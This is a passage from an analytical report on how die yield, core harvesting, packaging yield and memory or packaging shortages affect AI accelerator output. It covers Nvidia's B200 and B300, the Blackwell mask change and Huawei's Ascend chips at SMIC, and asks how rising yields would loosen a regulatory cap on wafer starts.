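Nvidia disabled the group partly because of yield. The Tech Report wrote that Nvidia described this as necessary to secure enough initial supply. TechPowerUp noted that the disabled group could be any of the 16, as one would expect if Nvidia chose it after testing each chip. PC Perspective's *GF110 is a new GPU* (2010) attributes the decision to both temperature and yield.

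Nvidia enabled the missing sixteenth group about seven months later in the GTX 580, which used a revised chip and which Nvidia described as "reengineered from the transistor-level up". According to Tom's Hardware's *GeForce GTX 580 And GF110*, engineers put slower transistors that leak less current in circuits where timing wasn't critical, and faster ones elsewhere. This saved enough power to enable the extra group and raise the clock speed from 700 to 772 MHz, which together increased peak arithmetic throughput by 18%.

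TSMC's process may well have improved during those months, but nobody outside the two companies can separate the effect of any improvement from that of the redesign. The GTX 580's extra cores therefore don't count as a yield gain.

Nvidia also kept selling chips with a group switched off. TechPowerUp lists the cheaper GTX 570 as using the same chip as the GTX 580, but with only 480 cores enabled. Some of those chips may have had a faulty group, and others may have been perfect chips that Nvidia cut down to meet demand at a lower price, but the specification is the same for both.

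The B200 and B300 are harder to compare because Nvidia publishes less about them. Nvidia's description of the B300 gives 160 cores for the full chip but not the number enabled in the product, and its comparison with the B200 has no row for cores. Other sources usually give 148 of 160 cores enabled for the B200. The unofficial hardware database prettydev-gpu lists 148 for the B300 too, but its entry gives the chip only 104 billion transistors, half of Nvidia's figure, so it isn't reliable.

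Performance figures are better evidence of how many cores are enabled. Nvidia rates both the B200 and the B300 at 5 quadrillion operations per second for dense 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. If each core does that arithmetic at the same rate per clock cycle on both chips, the B300 can't have many more cores enabled unless they run more slowly. Enabling all 160 would add only 8%. Extra cores alone therefore can't explain why the B300 is 50% faster than the B200 at dense 4-bit arithmetic and more than twice as fast at exponentials, which are used in language models to weight the words in the input.

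Nvidia therefore appears to have changed the cores themselves. But the cloud company Verda's *NVIDIA B300 vs B200 complete GPU comparison to date* reports a drop in 8-bit integer speed, from 4.5 quadrillion operations per second on the B200 to 0.15 quadrillion on the B300. Faulty cores couldn't cause such a drop without also slowing the other kinds of arithmetic. The most likely explanation is that Nvidia gave up most of the integer hardware in favour of the 4-bit arithmetic that customers want for running language models.

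Part of the B300's advantage also comes from outside the logic dies. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026), a benchmark study of the two accelerators, reports 192 GB of memory on the B200 and 288 GB on the B300. Nvidia also raised the maximum power from 1,200 to 1,400 watts. Better yields may have made the B300 cheaper to produce, but its higher performance seems to come from a revised design, more memory and more power.

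## Following good dies into finished accelerators

A die that passes its tests, with or without some cores switched off, still has to be packaged before it becomes part of an accelerator. Packaging ruins some good dies, and a shortage of memory or packaging capacity can leave others unused.

### From wafer test to final test

While the wafer is still whole, a machine presses fine probes against each die and records which ones work. A saw then cuts the dies apart, and the factory discards the failures. In TSMC's CoWoS process (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), machines bond the good dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory side by side onto an interposer, a thin layer of fine wiring that connects them. They attach the interposer to a larger base, the substrate, and the finished package goes through a final test. Epoch AI estimates that testing and cutting the wafer takes one to four weeks, and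 that packaging, assembly and final testing take about eight more.

The plant can't take a failed package apart and reuse its contents. In its cost study of the B200, Nvidia's two-die accelerator, Epoch AI therefore counts both logic dies and all the memory as lost. Its central assumptions are a wafer price of $17,000, a die yield of 60% and a memory price of $15 per gigabyte. If a wafer holds 60 candidate dies, the plant loses about $940 of working logic and $2,880 of memory with each failed B200 package.

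At a packaging yield of 80%, a plant has to assemble 125 B200s to finish 100. The 25 failures use up 50 good dies and 200 stacks of memory.

### Why two dies don't square the yield

A B200 needs two good dies. The plant tests dies before joining them and pairs good dies with good dies, so the number of possible accelerators is half the number of good dies. Squaring the die yield would give the chance that both dies work if the plant paired dies at random and tested them only after joining them. The table compares the two methods for 60 candidate dies of 814 mm² with α = 2, before any packaging losses.

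| | At 0.10 defects per cm² | At 0.05 defects per cm² | Yield gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die yield | 50.5% | 69.0% | 1.37 |
| Two-die accelerators per wafer, dies tested first | 15 | 21 | 1.37 |
| Two-die accelerators per wafer, dies paired untested | 8 | 14 | 1.87 |

A regulator who squared the yield would underestimate output at both dates and overestimate how much a wafer cap loosens.

However, faults that the wafer test misses affect a larger share of multi-die packages than of individual dies. Probes can't reproduce all the heat and speed of a working accelerator, so some faulty dies pass. If 1% of the dies that pass have a hidden fault, about 2% of two-die packages will contain at least one faulty die. These losses lower the packaging yield, even though the fault was in the die.

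### Epoch AI's conversion and its uncertainty

Epoch AI estimates wafer use by reversing the accounting identity:

wafers = units ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

For an accelerator with several dies, "dies per wafer" has to mean complete sets of dies per wafer. The B200 uses two dies, so a wafer with 60 candidate dies counts as 30 sets.

Epoch AI's B200 cost study assumes a die yield between 40 and 70%, with 60% most likely, and a packaging yield between 65 and 95%. With yields of 60% and 80%, a million B200s would require about 69,000 wafers. That number rises to 128,000 at the lowest yields and falls to 50,000 at the highest. Epoch AI samples from each full range, so its final estimates rarely combine two extremes, but an estimate from a single pair of yields could easily be off by a third.

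The assumed die yield of 60% is probably too low. If 60% of 814 mm² dies had no defects, the defect density would be about 0.07 per cm² with α = 2. The N5 family was already at 0.05 to 0.06 in late 2021, according to TSMC's chart, three years before the B200 went into volume production on a variant of it. Nvidia also sells the B200 with some cores switched off. In the running example, harvesting raises the sellable yield at 0.05 defects per cm² to 85%. Epoch AI based its range on large dies from comparable processes, and systematic losses, which the 85% leaves out, may lower the true yield. But if 85% is right, a million B200s need 29% fewer wafers than the central estimate, and removing every remaining defect could add only 18% to output, compared with 67% if the yield is 60%.

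Epoch AI's comparisons with outside estimates don't establish the die yield. Its figure of 187,000 CoWoS wafers for Nvidia in 2024 is close to JP Morgan's 192,000, but a count of packaging wafers doesn't depend on die yield. Epoch AI also divided Nvidia's $1.9 billion write-down of H20 accelerators, which US export rules had made unsellable in China, by its own estimated cost per chip. The result was 600,000 to 700,000 units, in line with independent reports. This is a weak test of die yield because the logic die is a small part of the chip's cost. Raising the die's yield from 50% to 85% would cut the cost of an H20 by only about 8%.

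### The Blackwell mask change

When Nvidia announced the B200 in March 2024, both the chip and its packaging were new. In *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200*, Patel, Xie and Tseng (2024) explained that interposers made from a single piece of silicon were reaching their size limit, because larger ones are hard to handle and have lower yields. Blackwell would be the first major high-volume product to use CoWoS-L packaging, in which small silicon bridges sit in an organic layer.

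In August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had changed a Blackwell mask, the plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, "to improve production yields". According to Nvidia's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2024), she also said that provisions for "low-yielding Blackwell material" had reduced the company's profit margin. When an analyst asked whether the packaging had also changed, chief executive Jensen Huang said only that the mask change was complete and that "the functionality of Blackwell is as it is", as Fierce Sensors quoted him.

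Huang was more direct in October. TechCentral quoted him as saying, "It was functional, but the design flaw caused the yield to be low," and reported that he called the flaw entirely Nvidia's fault and said TSMC had helped fix it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang admits AI chip design flaw was '100% Nvidia's fault'* reported that the corrected version was about to enter mass production. Epoch AI considers the yield problem resolved by late 2024, but still assumes a lower packaging yield in 2025 for CoWoS-L than for the older version with a silicon interposer.

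Nvidia published no yields from before or after the change, and its statements don't make clear whether the faulty dies failed at wafer test or only after packaging. Epoch AI treats the episode as a packaging problem. If that is right, a correction to the die raised the packaging yield, so a regulator can't assume that each term in the accounting identity improves only through work at the stage it measures.

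TSMC's process doesn't seem to have been at fault. A general rise in defects would also have hurt Hopper, Nvidia's previous generation, which used the same N5 family. But Kress said in August that Hopper supply had improved, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 680,000 H200s, a Hopper product, in the last quarter of 2024.

Mistaking a design fault for a high defect density would distort yield estimates for every other chip on the process. Suppose that 30% of Blackwell dies worked before the mask change and 69% worked afterwards, while the process stayed at 0.05 defects per cm². An analyst who attributed the initial 30% yield to random defects would calculate a density of 0.20, four times the true value. For a 100 mm² phone chip on the same process, the analyst would then predict a yield of 82% instead of 95%. The mask change would raise the output of working dies by a factor of 2.3,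 far more than any likely fall in defect density could on such a mature process.

Such a correction counts as a new design if a design is defined by its masks. A regulator using that definition would exclude many ordinary repairs from the yield gain, such as GlobalFoundries' fix for touching contacts, which also required a new mask pattern. If a design is defined by the chip's function, the corrected Blackwell is the same design, because it does the same work at the same speed. The GTX 580 would still count as new, because it was faster than the GTX 480.

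The functional definition suits a wafer cap better, because the cap is meant to limit computing power and a mask correction adds working accelerators just as a cleaner machine does. But a regulator should keep the two kinds of improvement separate when projecting future yields, because Nvidia can correct a particular flaw only once.

### The room left in packaging yield

TSMC's largest CoWoS package in volume production covers 5.5 reticles, or about 4,700 mm². TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026) reports that in August Jun He, who runs TSMC's advanced packaging, said the package's yield was consistently above 98% for several AI customers' products, and as high as 99% for some. On TSMC's October earnings call, chief executive C.C. Wei also called the yield of its largest packages very good (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*).

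These figures come from TSMC, which sells packaging, and the reports don't define a failure. TSMC may not count packages that fail because of a bad memory stack from a supplier. If the figures cover all losses, perfect packaging would add only 1 to 2% to the number of accelerators. Moving from 65%, the lowest yield in Epoch AI's B200 range, to 98% would have added 51%. For products that use mature CoWoS, most of the possible gain from better packaging has therefore already happened.

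Intel's competing process, EMIB-T, has more room to improve its yield. Chang and Chao mention reports that it yields about 90%, and raising that to 98% would add 9% to output. Google and Amazon have begun to use Intel's packaging for some accelerators, so the same logic wafers could produce more or fewer accelerators depending on which company packages the dies.

New packages could also make losses larger again. TSMC plans a 14-reticle version for 2028 that would hold about 10 large logic dies and 20 memory stacks. If each part had a 99.5% chance of working after assembly, 86% of those packages would work, compared with 95% of packages with the B200's two dies and eight stacks. The larger package would need a new accelerator design, so its early losses should be counted in the next generation's estimate.

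### When extra dies become extra accelerators

The accounting identity assumes that a plant can package every good die. When other parts may run short, the scarcest one sets the limit:

accelerators = packaging yield × min(good dies ÷ dies per accelerator, memory sets, packaging slots)

A memory set is enough memory for one accelerator, and a packaging slot is the capacity to assemble one package. Better die yield increases only the first quantity inside the brackets. Better packaging yield raises output whichever quantity is scarce, because fewer dies, memory sets and packaging slots are wasted.

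Suppose a factory starts 10,000 wafers of H100s, finishes 95% of them and packages 97% of the assembled dies successfully. Halving the defect density from 0.10 to 0.05 per cm² would raise the number of good dies from 288,000 to 393,000 with α = 2. With unlimited memory, accelerator output would rise by 37%. With only 300,000 memory sets, it would rise by 4%, from 279,000 to 291,000. The remaining 93,000 good dies would go into storage, and an auditor would have to keep track of them.

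Accelerator makers faced shortages of this kind in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic wafers that year, but 87% of its CoWoS packaging capacity and 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value. In a second Epoch AI estimate, the shares are 12% for logic and more than 90% for the other two. This estimate assumes that accelerators are sold 16 weeks after their logic dies are finished, not 10, so it compares the same chips with an earlier, smaller supply of wafers. It also treats unsold inventory differently. Both estimates suggest that packaging and memory were scarcer than logic wafers.

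The main shortage moved from packaging to memory during the year. The four companies used 99% of CoWoS packaging capacity in the first quarter and 84% in the last, after TSMC had expanded it. Their share of memory reached 97% by the end of the year, partly because a B300 has 288 GB while an H100 has 80 GB. At that point, better die yield would mostly have saved Nvidia money on wafers.

### Supply in late 2026

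Logic wafers became scarce in 2026, when the main accelerator designers moved to TSMC's 3 nm process at about the same time. In March, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) called these wafers the dominant bottleneck and described CoWoS as tight but easing. It estimated that AI chips, including the processors and network chips that accompany accelerators, would take just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC lacks the cleanroom space to expand quickly, and the additional 3 nm factory it announced in October won't start volume production until the first half of 2028.

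Chiam and colleagues also calculated that if phone makers gave up a quarter of their 3 nm wafers, the 109,000 wafers freed would be enough for about 700,000 of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, the generation after Blackwell, provided there was enough memory and packaging. That is about six per wafer, compared with 15 to 21 two-die accelerators in the running example. Rubin's companion chips also use 3 nm wafers, which may explain some of the difference, and yields on the newer process may be lower.

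Packaging also remained a constraint. In July, Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In August, Jun He, TSMC's packaging chief, said the company was getting very close to meeting demand, according to TrendForce. But in late October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* still described packaging as one of the tightest parts of the supply chain.

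Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reported market talk of at least 200,000 CoWoS packaging wafers a month, about twice what Epoch AI expects for the end of 2026. If packages keep getting larger, fewer will fit on each wafer, so the number of accelerators would grow more slowly than the number of packaging wafers.

Memory supply may take longer to catch up. Jun He expects shortages of memory and of ABF substrates, the bases under the interposers, over the next few years. Chiam and colleagues estimate that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory. Prices for ordinary memory have also risen so much that its makers have less reason to switch production to high-bandwidth memory.

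### How a cap would change the bottleneck

A cap on wafers would make good dies the scarce part if it allowed fewer of them than the available memory and packaging could use. In 2025, a cap of 400,000 accelerator wafers would have had no effect, since the four designers used only about 345,000. A cap of 200,000 would have left about 40% of their memory and packaging unused. Every extra good die could then have gone into an accelerator until yield had risen by a factor of about 1.7, so the running example's full 1.37-fold gain would have reached customers.

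Even if die yield doesn't limit accelerator production at first, it eventually will if the number of wafers stays fixed while memory and packaging expand. TSMC expects its advanced packaging capacity to grow by more than 80% a year through 2027, according to Chang and Chao.

TSMC might expand packaging capacity more slowly under a cap. Chiam and colleagues write that TSMC already plans CoWoS capacity around the supply of 3 nm wafers, because packaging machines are useless without dies. But TSMC knows its yields better than any regulator does, so it could build enough packaging capacity for the extra good dies before they arrive.

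## Calculating how much the cap loosens

A regulator can combine the die count, the defect densities and the harvesting model into one forecast. Suppose a cap allows 10,000 wafer starts, and the factory uses them all for H100s and loses no wafers or packages.

1. At 60 candidate dies per wafer, the factory prints 600,000 dies.
2. At 0.10 defects per cm², 72.2% of them are sellable, which gives about 433,000.
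3. At 0.05 defects per cm², 85.0% are sellable, which gives about 510,000.
4. The yield gain is 510,000 ÷ 433,000, or 1.18.

To get the extra 77,000 dies at the original yield, the factory would have needed about 1,770 more wafers. The higher yield has therefore loosened the 10,000-wafer cap as much as if the regulator had raised it to about 11,770.

If the factory finishes 95% of its wafers and the packaging plant successfully assembles 97% of its packages, output rises from 399,000 to 470,000 accelerators. This is still a gain of 1.18 times, because constant losses reduce both totals in the same proportion. If those two rates also rose to 97% and 99%, the gain would be 1.23 times.

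### The ceiling on any gain

Even a regulator with no forecast of defect density can put an upper limit on the gain. Let N be the number of candidate dies per wafer, Y₁ the starting yield and Y₂ a later one. With a fixed design, N stays the same, so

yield gain = NY₂ ÷ NY₁ = Y₂ ÷ Y₁

No factory can sell more dies than it prints, so Y₂ is at most 1, and the gain is at most 1 ÷ Y₁. For the running example, the limit is 1 ÷ 0.722, or 1.38.

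The proof uses no yield model, so it holds however defects cluster and however many spare cores the chip has. It also holds if the maker relaxes its tests. A company that at first sold only perfect H100s would start at a yield of 44%, so its number of good dies per wafer could rise by a factor of at most 2.26. It could get part of that increase in a day by accepting dies with faulty cores.

Line and packaging losses raise the ceiling because they leave more dies to recover. With the 95% and 97% yields above, only 66.5% of the printed dies become accelerators at first, so the ceiling is 1.50.

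The limit applies to the number of chips, but computing power per wafer can grow a little further. If every die were perfect and Nvidia enabled all 144 cores instead of 132, a wafer would have 1.51 times as many working cores as it did at the start. A smaller die can also raise the number of chips above the limit, since it increases N, but it requires a new design.

### How old the node was at each launch

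How close a factory comes to the ceiling depends mostly on how much of the learning happened before the accelerator's launch. The node ages in TSMC's annual report for 2025 imply that N3 and N4 started in 2022, N4P in 2023 and N3P in 2024. N5 started in spring 2020. The report's N7 entry covers only consumer electronics and cars, but Tom's Hardware's *US sanctions freeze Huawei's Ascend AI chips on older 7nm process node* gives 2018 as the year TSMC introduced 7 nm.

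Nvidia launched the A100, the H100's predecessor, in May 2020 and announced full production of the H100 in September 2022. In a 2026 comparison of Nvidia and Huawei, Epoch AI dates the B200 to late 2024 and Rubin, which uses N3P, to the second half of 2026.

| Accelerator | Process family and its start | Accelerator's start | Age of family | Age of closest variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | N7, 2018 | May 2020 | About 2 years | Not known |
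| H100 | N5, spring 2020 | September 2022 | 2.4 years | Under 1 year (N4) |
| B200 | N5, spring 2020 | Late 2024 | 4.5 years | 1 to 2 years (N4P) |
| Rubin | N3, 2022 | Second half of 2026 | About 4 years | About 2 years (N3P) |

The age of the process family is the better guide to random defects, because TSMC plots a single defect curve for N5 and N4. Nvidia launched each of the four chips only after its process family had been in production for about two years.

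Phone chips are usually the first to use a new node because their small dies can be sold profitably at defect densities that would ruin most accelerator dies. Huawei plans the same order for LogicFolding, its method of stacking two layers of logic. Epoch AI expects several generations of phone chips to use LogicFolding before the first accelerator does in 2030, which would give the manufacturer tens of millions of small chips to learn from.

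The B200's process family was unusually old because Nvidia stayed on it for a second generation. Patel and colleagues wrote in March 2024 that Nvidia had never before launched a new data-centre chip without moving to a new node, and they attributed the change to problems with TSMC's original 3 nm process.

### An accelerator launched on a new node

If an accelerator launched just as its node entered volume production, the capped factory would get nearly the whole benefit of yield learning. If defect density started at 0.10 per cm² and settled at 0.04, one of the floors that fit N5's history, the number of perfect H100-sized dies would eventually rise by a factor of 1.63. With harvesting, the factor would be 1.22, and 10,000 wafers would give 527,000 sellable dies instead of 433,000. These figures assume that defects land independently. If they cluster with α = 2, the factors are 1.46 for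 perfect dies and 1.19 with harvesting.

Feynman, the Nvidia generation after Rubin, could come close to this case. Epoch AI expects it to ship in 2028 on A16, which TSMC aims to have in production by that year. However, some of the learning from N2, TSMC's 2 nm process, would carry over to A16. TSMC describes A16 as built on its 2 nm technology and design rules, with the power wiring moved to the back of the wafer. Engineers will have spent two years or more removing defects from the parts that A16 shares with N2, but they will still be learning to make the new wiring.

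Feynman will also reportedly stack one logic die on another. If the manufacturer tests the dies first and stacks only good ones, the gain stays at 1.22. But some bonding machines join two whole wafers face to face, so the manufacturer can't sort the dies first. The gain would then be squared, to 1.48, as it would for any dies paired without testing.

### An accelerator launched on a mature node

The H100 entered full production about 9.5 quarters after N5 did. The curves fitted to N5 give a defect density at that point of 0.040 per cm² if the floor is 0.02, and 0.046 if the floor is 0.04. By then, TSMC had removed between 75% and 91% of the avoidable defects that N5 had in its first quarter.

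On the same curves, the number of good dies per wafer rises by a further factor of 1.05 to 1.17 if only perfect dies count, and 1.02 to 1.07 with harvesting. At launch, 86 to 88% of H100 dies would have been sellable, so eliminating all defects could have added at most 16%. The running example, which starts at 0.10, therefore describes an H100 launched two years before the real one. A cap set in late 2022 would have loosened much less than in the example.

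Under the fitted curves, the number of good dies per wafer keeps rising for years after an accelerator's launch, as is commonly claimed, because defect density approaches its floor without ever reaching it. But the rise is small. For the B200, which launched about 18 quarters after N5 entered production, the curves predict a further gain of only 0.2 to 1.6% with harvesting.

The claim is stronger for losses caused by the chip's own design. A new design can contain layout faults that no earlier product on the node had, and engineers start finding them only when they make the chip. If the H100's systematic yield had started at 90% and risen to 97%, its total gain with harvesting would have been a factor of 1.10 to 1.15. Blackwell's mask change repaired a fault of this kind on a process more than four years old.

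A mature node therefore doesn't prove that the gain will be small. It limits the gain from reducing random defects, but a regulator needs the accelerator's own starting yield to estimate the limit on the rest.

### Huawei's Ascend accelerators

The gain can be far larger when a factory starts with a low yield. The best-known possible case is Huawei, whose Ascend accelerators come partly from SMIC, China's leading foundry. US export controls keep SMIC from buying extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so it has to use an older kind and split the pattern of a fine layer across several exposures. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* notes that EUV needs fewer steps, which improves both cost and yield.

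The claim that Ascend yields doubled comes from the Financial Times. According to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025), the newspaper reported in February 2025 that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips was close to 40%, up from 20% a year earlier. The newspaper also reported that the production line was profitable for the first time and that Huawei was aiming for a 60% yield.

If the figures are right and describe the same chip, output per wafer doubled. The Ascend 910C contains two dies of about 665 mm² each. A wafer has room for roughly 76 such dies, so 10,000 wafers would give 76,000 accelerators at a 20% yield and 152,000 at 40%, before line and packaging losses. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. At that rate, SMIC would start 10,000 wafers in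 about a week.

A doubling of good dies per wafer in a year is physically plausible. On a 665 mm² die with α = 2, it would require the defect density to fall from 0.37 to 0.17 per cm², or by 53%. N5's defect density fell by 45% in five quarters.

The starting figure is doubtful, though. One source of the 20% for the 910B, the chip whose dies go into the 910C, was an earlier Korean report. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* found that translations of the report differed. In some, four out of five processors were unusable, while in others the same share had defects but might still work with some cores switched off. Tom's Hardware doubted that the total yield was as low as 20%, because making the chips would then have made no financial sense.

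On the second reading, the 20% and 40% are shares of perfect dies. If the Ascend also had plenty of spare cores and the same 40% unrepairable area assumed for the H100, its sellable yield would have risen from 53% to 69%, a factor of 1.32 instead of 2.

The dates also conflict. In November 2024, TrendForce's *Huawei Set to Mass-Produce Ascend 910C AI Chips by Early 2025* (2024) gave a 20% yield for the 910C, citing a Taiwanese newspaper that cited Reuters. If that figure was current, the yield doubled in three months. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* cites JP Morgan analysts who think a wafer takes about six months to get through SMIC's factory and packaging takes two more. Engineers could hardly have doubled the yield in half the time a wafer spends in the factory. More likely, the November report repeated an old number, or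 the two figures measure different things.

Later estimates were lower than the Financial Times figure. In May 2025, TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* reported that Vijay Rakesh of the investment bank Mizuho estimated the 910C's yield at around 30%. Morgan Stanley also used 30% for the 910B in 2025, according to Wccftech. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports a yield of about 20% for Cambricon, another Chinese designer that uses SMIC. In September, Patel and colleagues called SMIC's 7 nm yields poor.

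SMIC also didn't make all the dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, and Epoch AI mentions a teardown of a 910C that found TSMC logic dies. If the reported yields are averages across both foundries, they could have doubled without improvement at SMIC. For example, a 20% yield on SMIC dies and a 60% yield on an equal number of TSMC dies would average 40%.

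We can't infer die yield from the number of finished accelerators either, because memory may also limit production. In August 2025 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) cited a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascends domestically that year. Patel and colleagues thought that was far too low. They forecast 805,000, including those with TSMC dies, and expected memory to keep Huawei from making more.

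This is fairly good evidence that SMIC's yields on large dies were low in 2024 and early 2025, probably between 20 and 40%, but weak evidence that they doubled. Every figure came from unnamed sources or bank analysts, and neither Huawei nor SMIC appears to have confirmed any of them or defined what it counted as a good die.

Nobody seems to have published a newer Ascend yield in 2026, but Huawei's latest design offers some indirect evidence. The Ascend 950 has two logic dies of about 400 mm² each, down from about 665 mm² in the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them mainly to improve yield, because it now depends much more on SMIC. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* notes that Huawei's 2026 chip is less powerful than its predecessor, and suggests SMIC may be part of the reason.

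Epoch AI also illustrates the problem with a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip. If 70% of those chips work, the Poisson model gives a 12% yield for an 800 mm² die at the same defect density. The 910C's dies would yield 18%, or 26% with α = 2. The 70% is an assumption, so the calculation doesn't contradict the reported 40% yield.

The 950's smaller dies will make any future report of Ascend yields hard to interpret. Suppose SMIC's defect density stays at 0.17, the value implied by a 40% yield on the 910C's dies with α = 2. A 400 mm² die would yield 55%, and each wafer would give about 37 pairs of good dies instead of 15. That is 2.5 times as many accelerators without any yield learning. Each 950 is weaker than a 910C, so computing power per wafer would rise by a factor of only about 1.5 on Epoch AI's performance measure. The 950 also uses a newer SMIC process, which may have more defects at first.

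SMIC also shows that node age alone is a poor guide to yield. Tom's Hardware dates SMIC's first 7 nm chips to 2021, so the reported yields of 20 to 40% come from a process family three or four years old. According to the fitted curves, about 90% of H100 dies on N5 would have been sellable at that age.

Improving yield can multiply the number of good dies per wafer by at most 5 for a factory that starts at 20%, and by at most 2.5 for one that starts at 40%. Going from 40% to Huawei's target of 60% would multiply it by 1.5. Morgan Stanley forecasts that the 910B's yield will rise from 30% in 2025 to 70% by 2027, which would multiply it by 2.3. To achieve that, SMIC would have to cut its defect density by 14 to 16% every quarter for two years, depending on the yield model. TSMC, with better machines, cut the defect density of its N5 process by about 11% a quarter in the first year and a half.

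Patel and colleagues describe raising yield as a way for SMIC to make more Ascend dies without using more wafers for them, and write that SMIC's best engineers are working on it. If a regulator capped SMIC and TSMC at the same number of wafer starts, SMIC's output could therefore grow much faster than TSMC's, though from a lower level.

### Which input matters most

The table starts from the running example, with its gain of 1.18, and changes one input at a time. Each input varies over roughly the range consistent with the public evidence.

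| Input | Values tried | Yield gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting defect density | 0.06 to 0.15 per cm² | 1.03 to 1.38 |
| Packaging yield | Constant, or rising from 80 to 98% | 1.18 to 1.44 |
| Unrepairable share of the die | 20 to 60% | 1.08 to 1.28 |
| Final defect density | 0.06 to 0.02 per cm² | 1.14 to 1.30 |
| Die area | 400 to 858 mm² | 1.08 to 1.19 |
| Clustering | α = 0.3 to no clustering | 1.09 to 1.18 |
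| Systematic yield | Constant, or rising from 90 to 97% | 1.18 to 1.27 |
| Candidate dies per wafer | 60 to 67 | 1.18 |

Starting defect density has the largest effect. The reason is visible in the Poisson version of the calculation, where u is the unrepairable share, A the die's area, and D₁ and D₂ the starting and final densities:

yield gain = e^(uA(D₁ − D₂))

The gain depends on the difference between the two densities, so a modest percentage error in one of them can cause a large percentage error in the difference. If the true starting density is 0.11 instead of 0.10, the predicted rise in output goes from 18% to 22%. If u or A were 10% higher instead, the predicted rise would be only about 20%.

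Packaging comes next, but only for an accelerator with a new kind of package.

Ignoring harvesting would raise the predicted gain from 1.18 to 1.50, a larger error than choosing the wrong value for most of these inputs would cause. The choice of yield model matters little once spare cores compensate for most of the defects.

If each wafer held 67 candidate dies instead of 60, the capped factory would make about 12% more sellable dies at both dates, 484,000 at the start and 569,000 at the end. The percentage gain between the two dates would be the same.

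Errors can also combine. If the starting density, final density and unrepairable share all had the values in their ranges that give the smallest gain (taking 0.05 as the final density, so that defects still fall), the gain would be 1.02. With the values that give the largest gain, it would be 1.89. A regulator could narrow this range most easily by obtaining the accelerator's current sellable yield, which would replace the estimates of starting density, die area and unrepairable share in the ceiling formula.

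### The gain year by year

A total gain gives no indication of when the extra chips arrive. Under the exponential rule for defect density, the number of sellable dies per wafer grows at a rate of

uA(D₁ − F)/τ × e^(−t/τ)

per quarter, where F is the floor, τ the time constant and t the number of quarters since launch. For the accelerator launched on a new node, F is 0.04 and τ is 3.6 quarters. Growth starts at 5.4% a quarter, drops to 1.8% after a year and to 0.6% after two.

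The next table gives the resulting growth over each year, assuming defects land independently. The last column uses 0.02, the lower of the two floors for N5, which leaves the H100 the most room to improve.

| Year after launch | New node, perfect dies | New node, with harvesting | H100 on N5, with harvesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 39% | 14% | 3.1% |
| Second | 11% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| Third | 3.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
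| Fourth | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

On the new node, each year's growth is roughly a third of the previous year's. With harvesting, the gain over four years is a factor of 1.21, an average of about 5% a year, but nearly two-thirds of the extra dies per wafer come in the first year.

The table compares yields at the start and end of each year, but a factory's annual output depends on the yields in between. If the new-node factory starts its 10,000 wafers evenly over each year, it makes about 468,000 sellable dies in the first year, 507,000 in the second and 520,000 in the third. The first-year total is 8% more than the factory would have made at its launch yield. Annual output then grows by 8% in the second year and by under 3% in the third.

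SMIC's yield could improve more slowly. If JP Morgan's estimate is right, a change to one of the first manufacturing steps takes about eight months to show up in finished accelerators. A low-yield factory also starts on the flat early part of the S-shaped yield curve.

A new chip generation can increase the computing power of each wafer more than yield learning does. Each of the B300's two dies performs about 1.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 die. Using 4-bit numbers, each B300 die performs about 3.4 times as many operations per second as an H100 die does with 8-bit numbers.

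## Writing and auditing a cap that allows for yield

A regulator who caps wafer starts can deal with rising yield in five ways. The table applies each to the running example, in which the sellable yield of H100 dies rises from 72% to 85% and the regulator wants output to stay near the 433,000 dies that 10,000 wafers produce at 72% yield.

| Rule | Wafers at first → later | Sellable dies at first → later | What the regulator must know |
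|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the drift | 10,000 → 10,000 | 433,000 → 510,000 | Wafer starts |
| Set the limit for mature yield | 8,500 → 8,500 | 368,000 → 433,000 | A forecast of mature yield |
| Lower the limit on a fixed schedule | 10,000 → 8,500 | 433,000 → 433,000 if the forecast is right | A forecast for each period |
| Adjust the limit to measured yield | 10,000 → 8,500 | 433,000 → 433,000 | Audited yield in each period |
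| Cap good dies or packages | 10,000 → 8,500, by the maker's choice | 433,000 → 433,000 | A reliable count of dies or packages |

The figure of 8,500 comes from holding the number of sellable dies constant: 10,000 × 72.2 ÷ 85.0 ≈ 8,500.

### Choosing a rule

Letting the cap loosen as yields rise is the easiest choice to enforce, because inspectors only have to count wafer starts. It suits an accelerator on a mature process. If a regulator had capped the H100 when it entered full production, the decline in random defects would have loosened the cap by only 2 to 7%, which would hardly justify auditing yields. This approach is a poor choice for SMIC, where a starting yield of 20 to 40% would leave room for the number of good dies per wafer to more than double.

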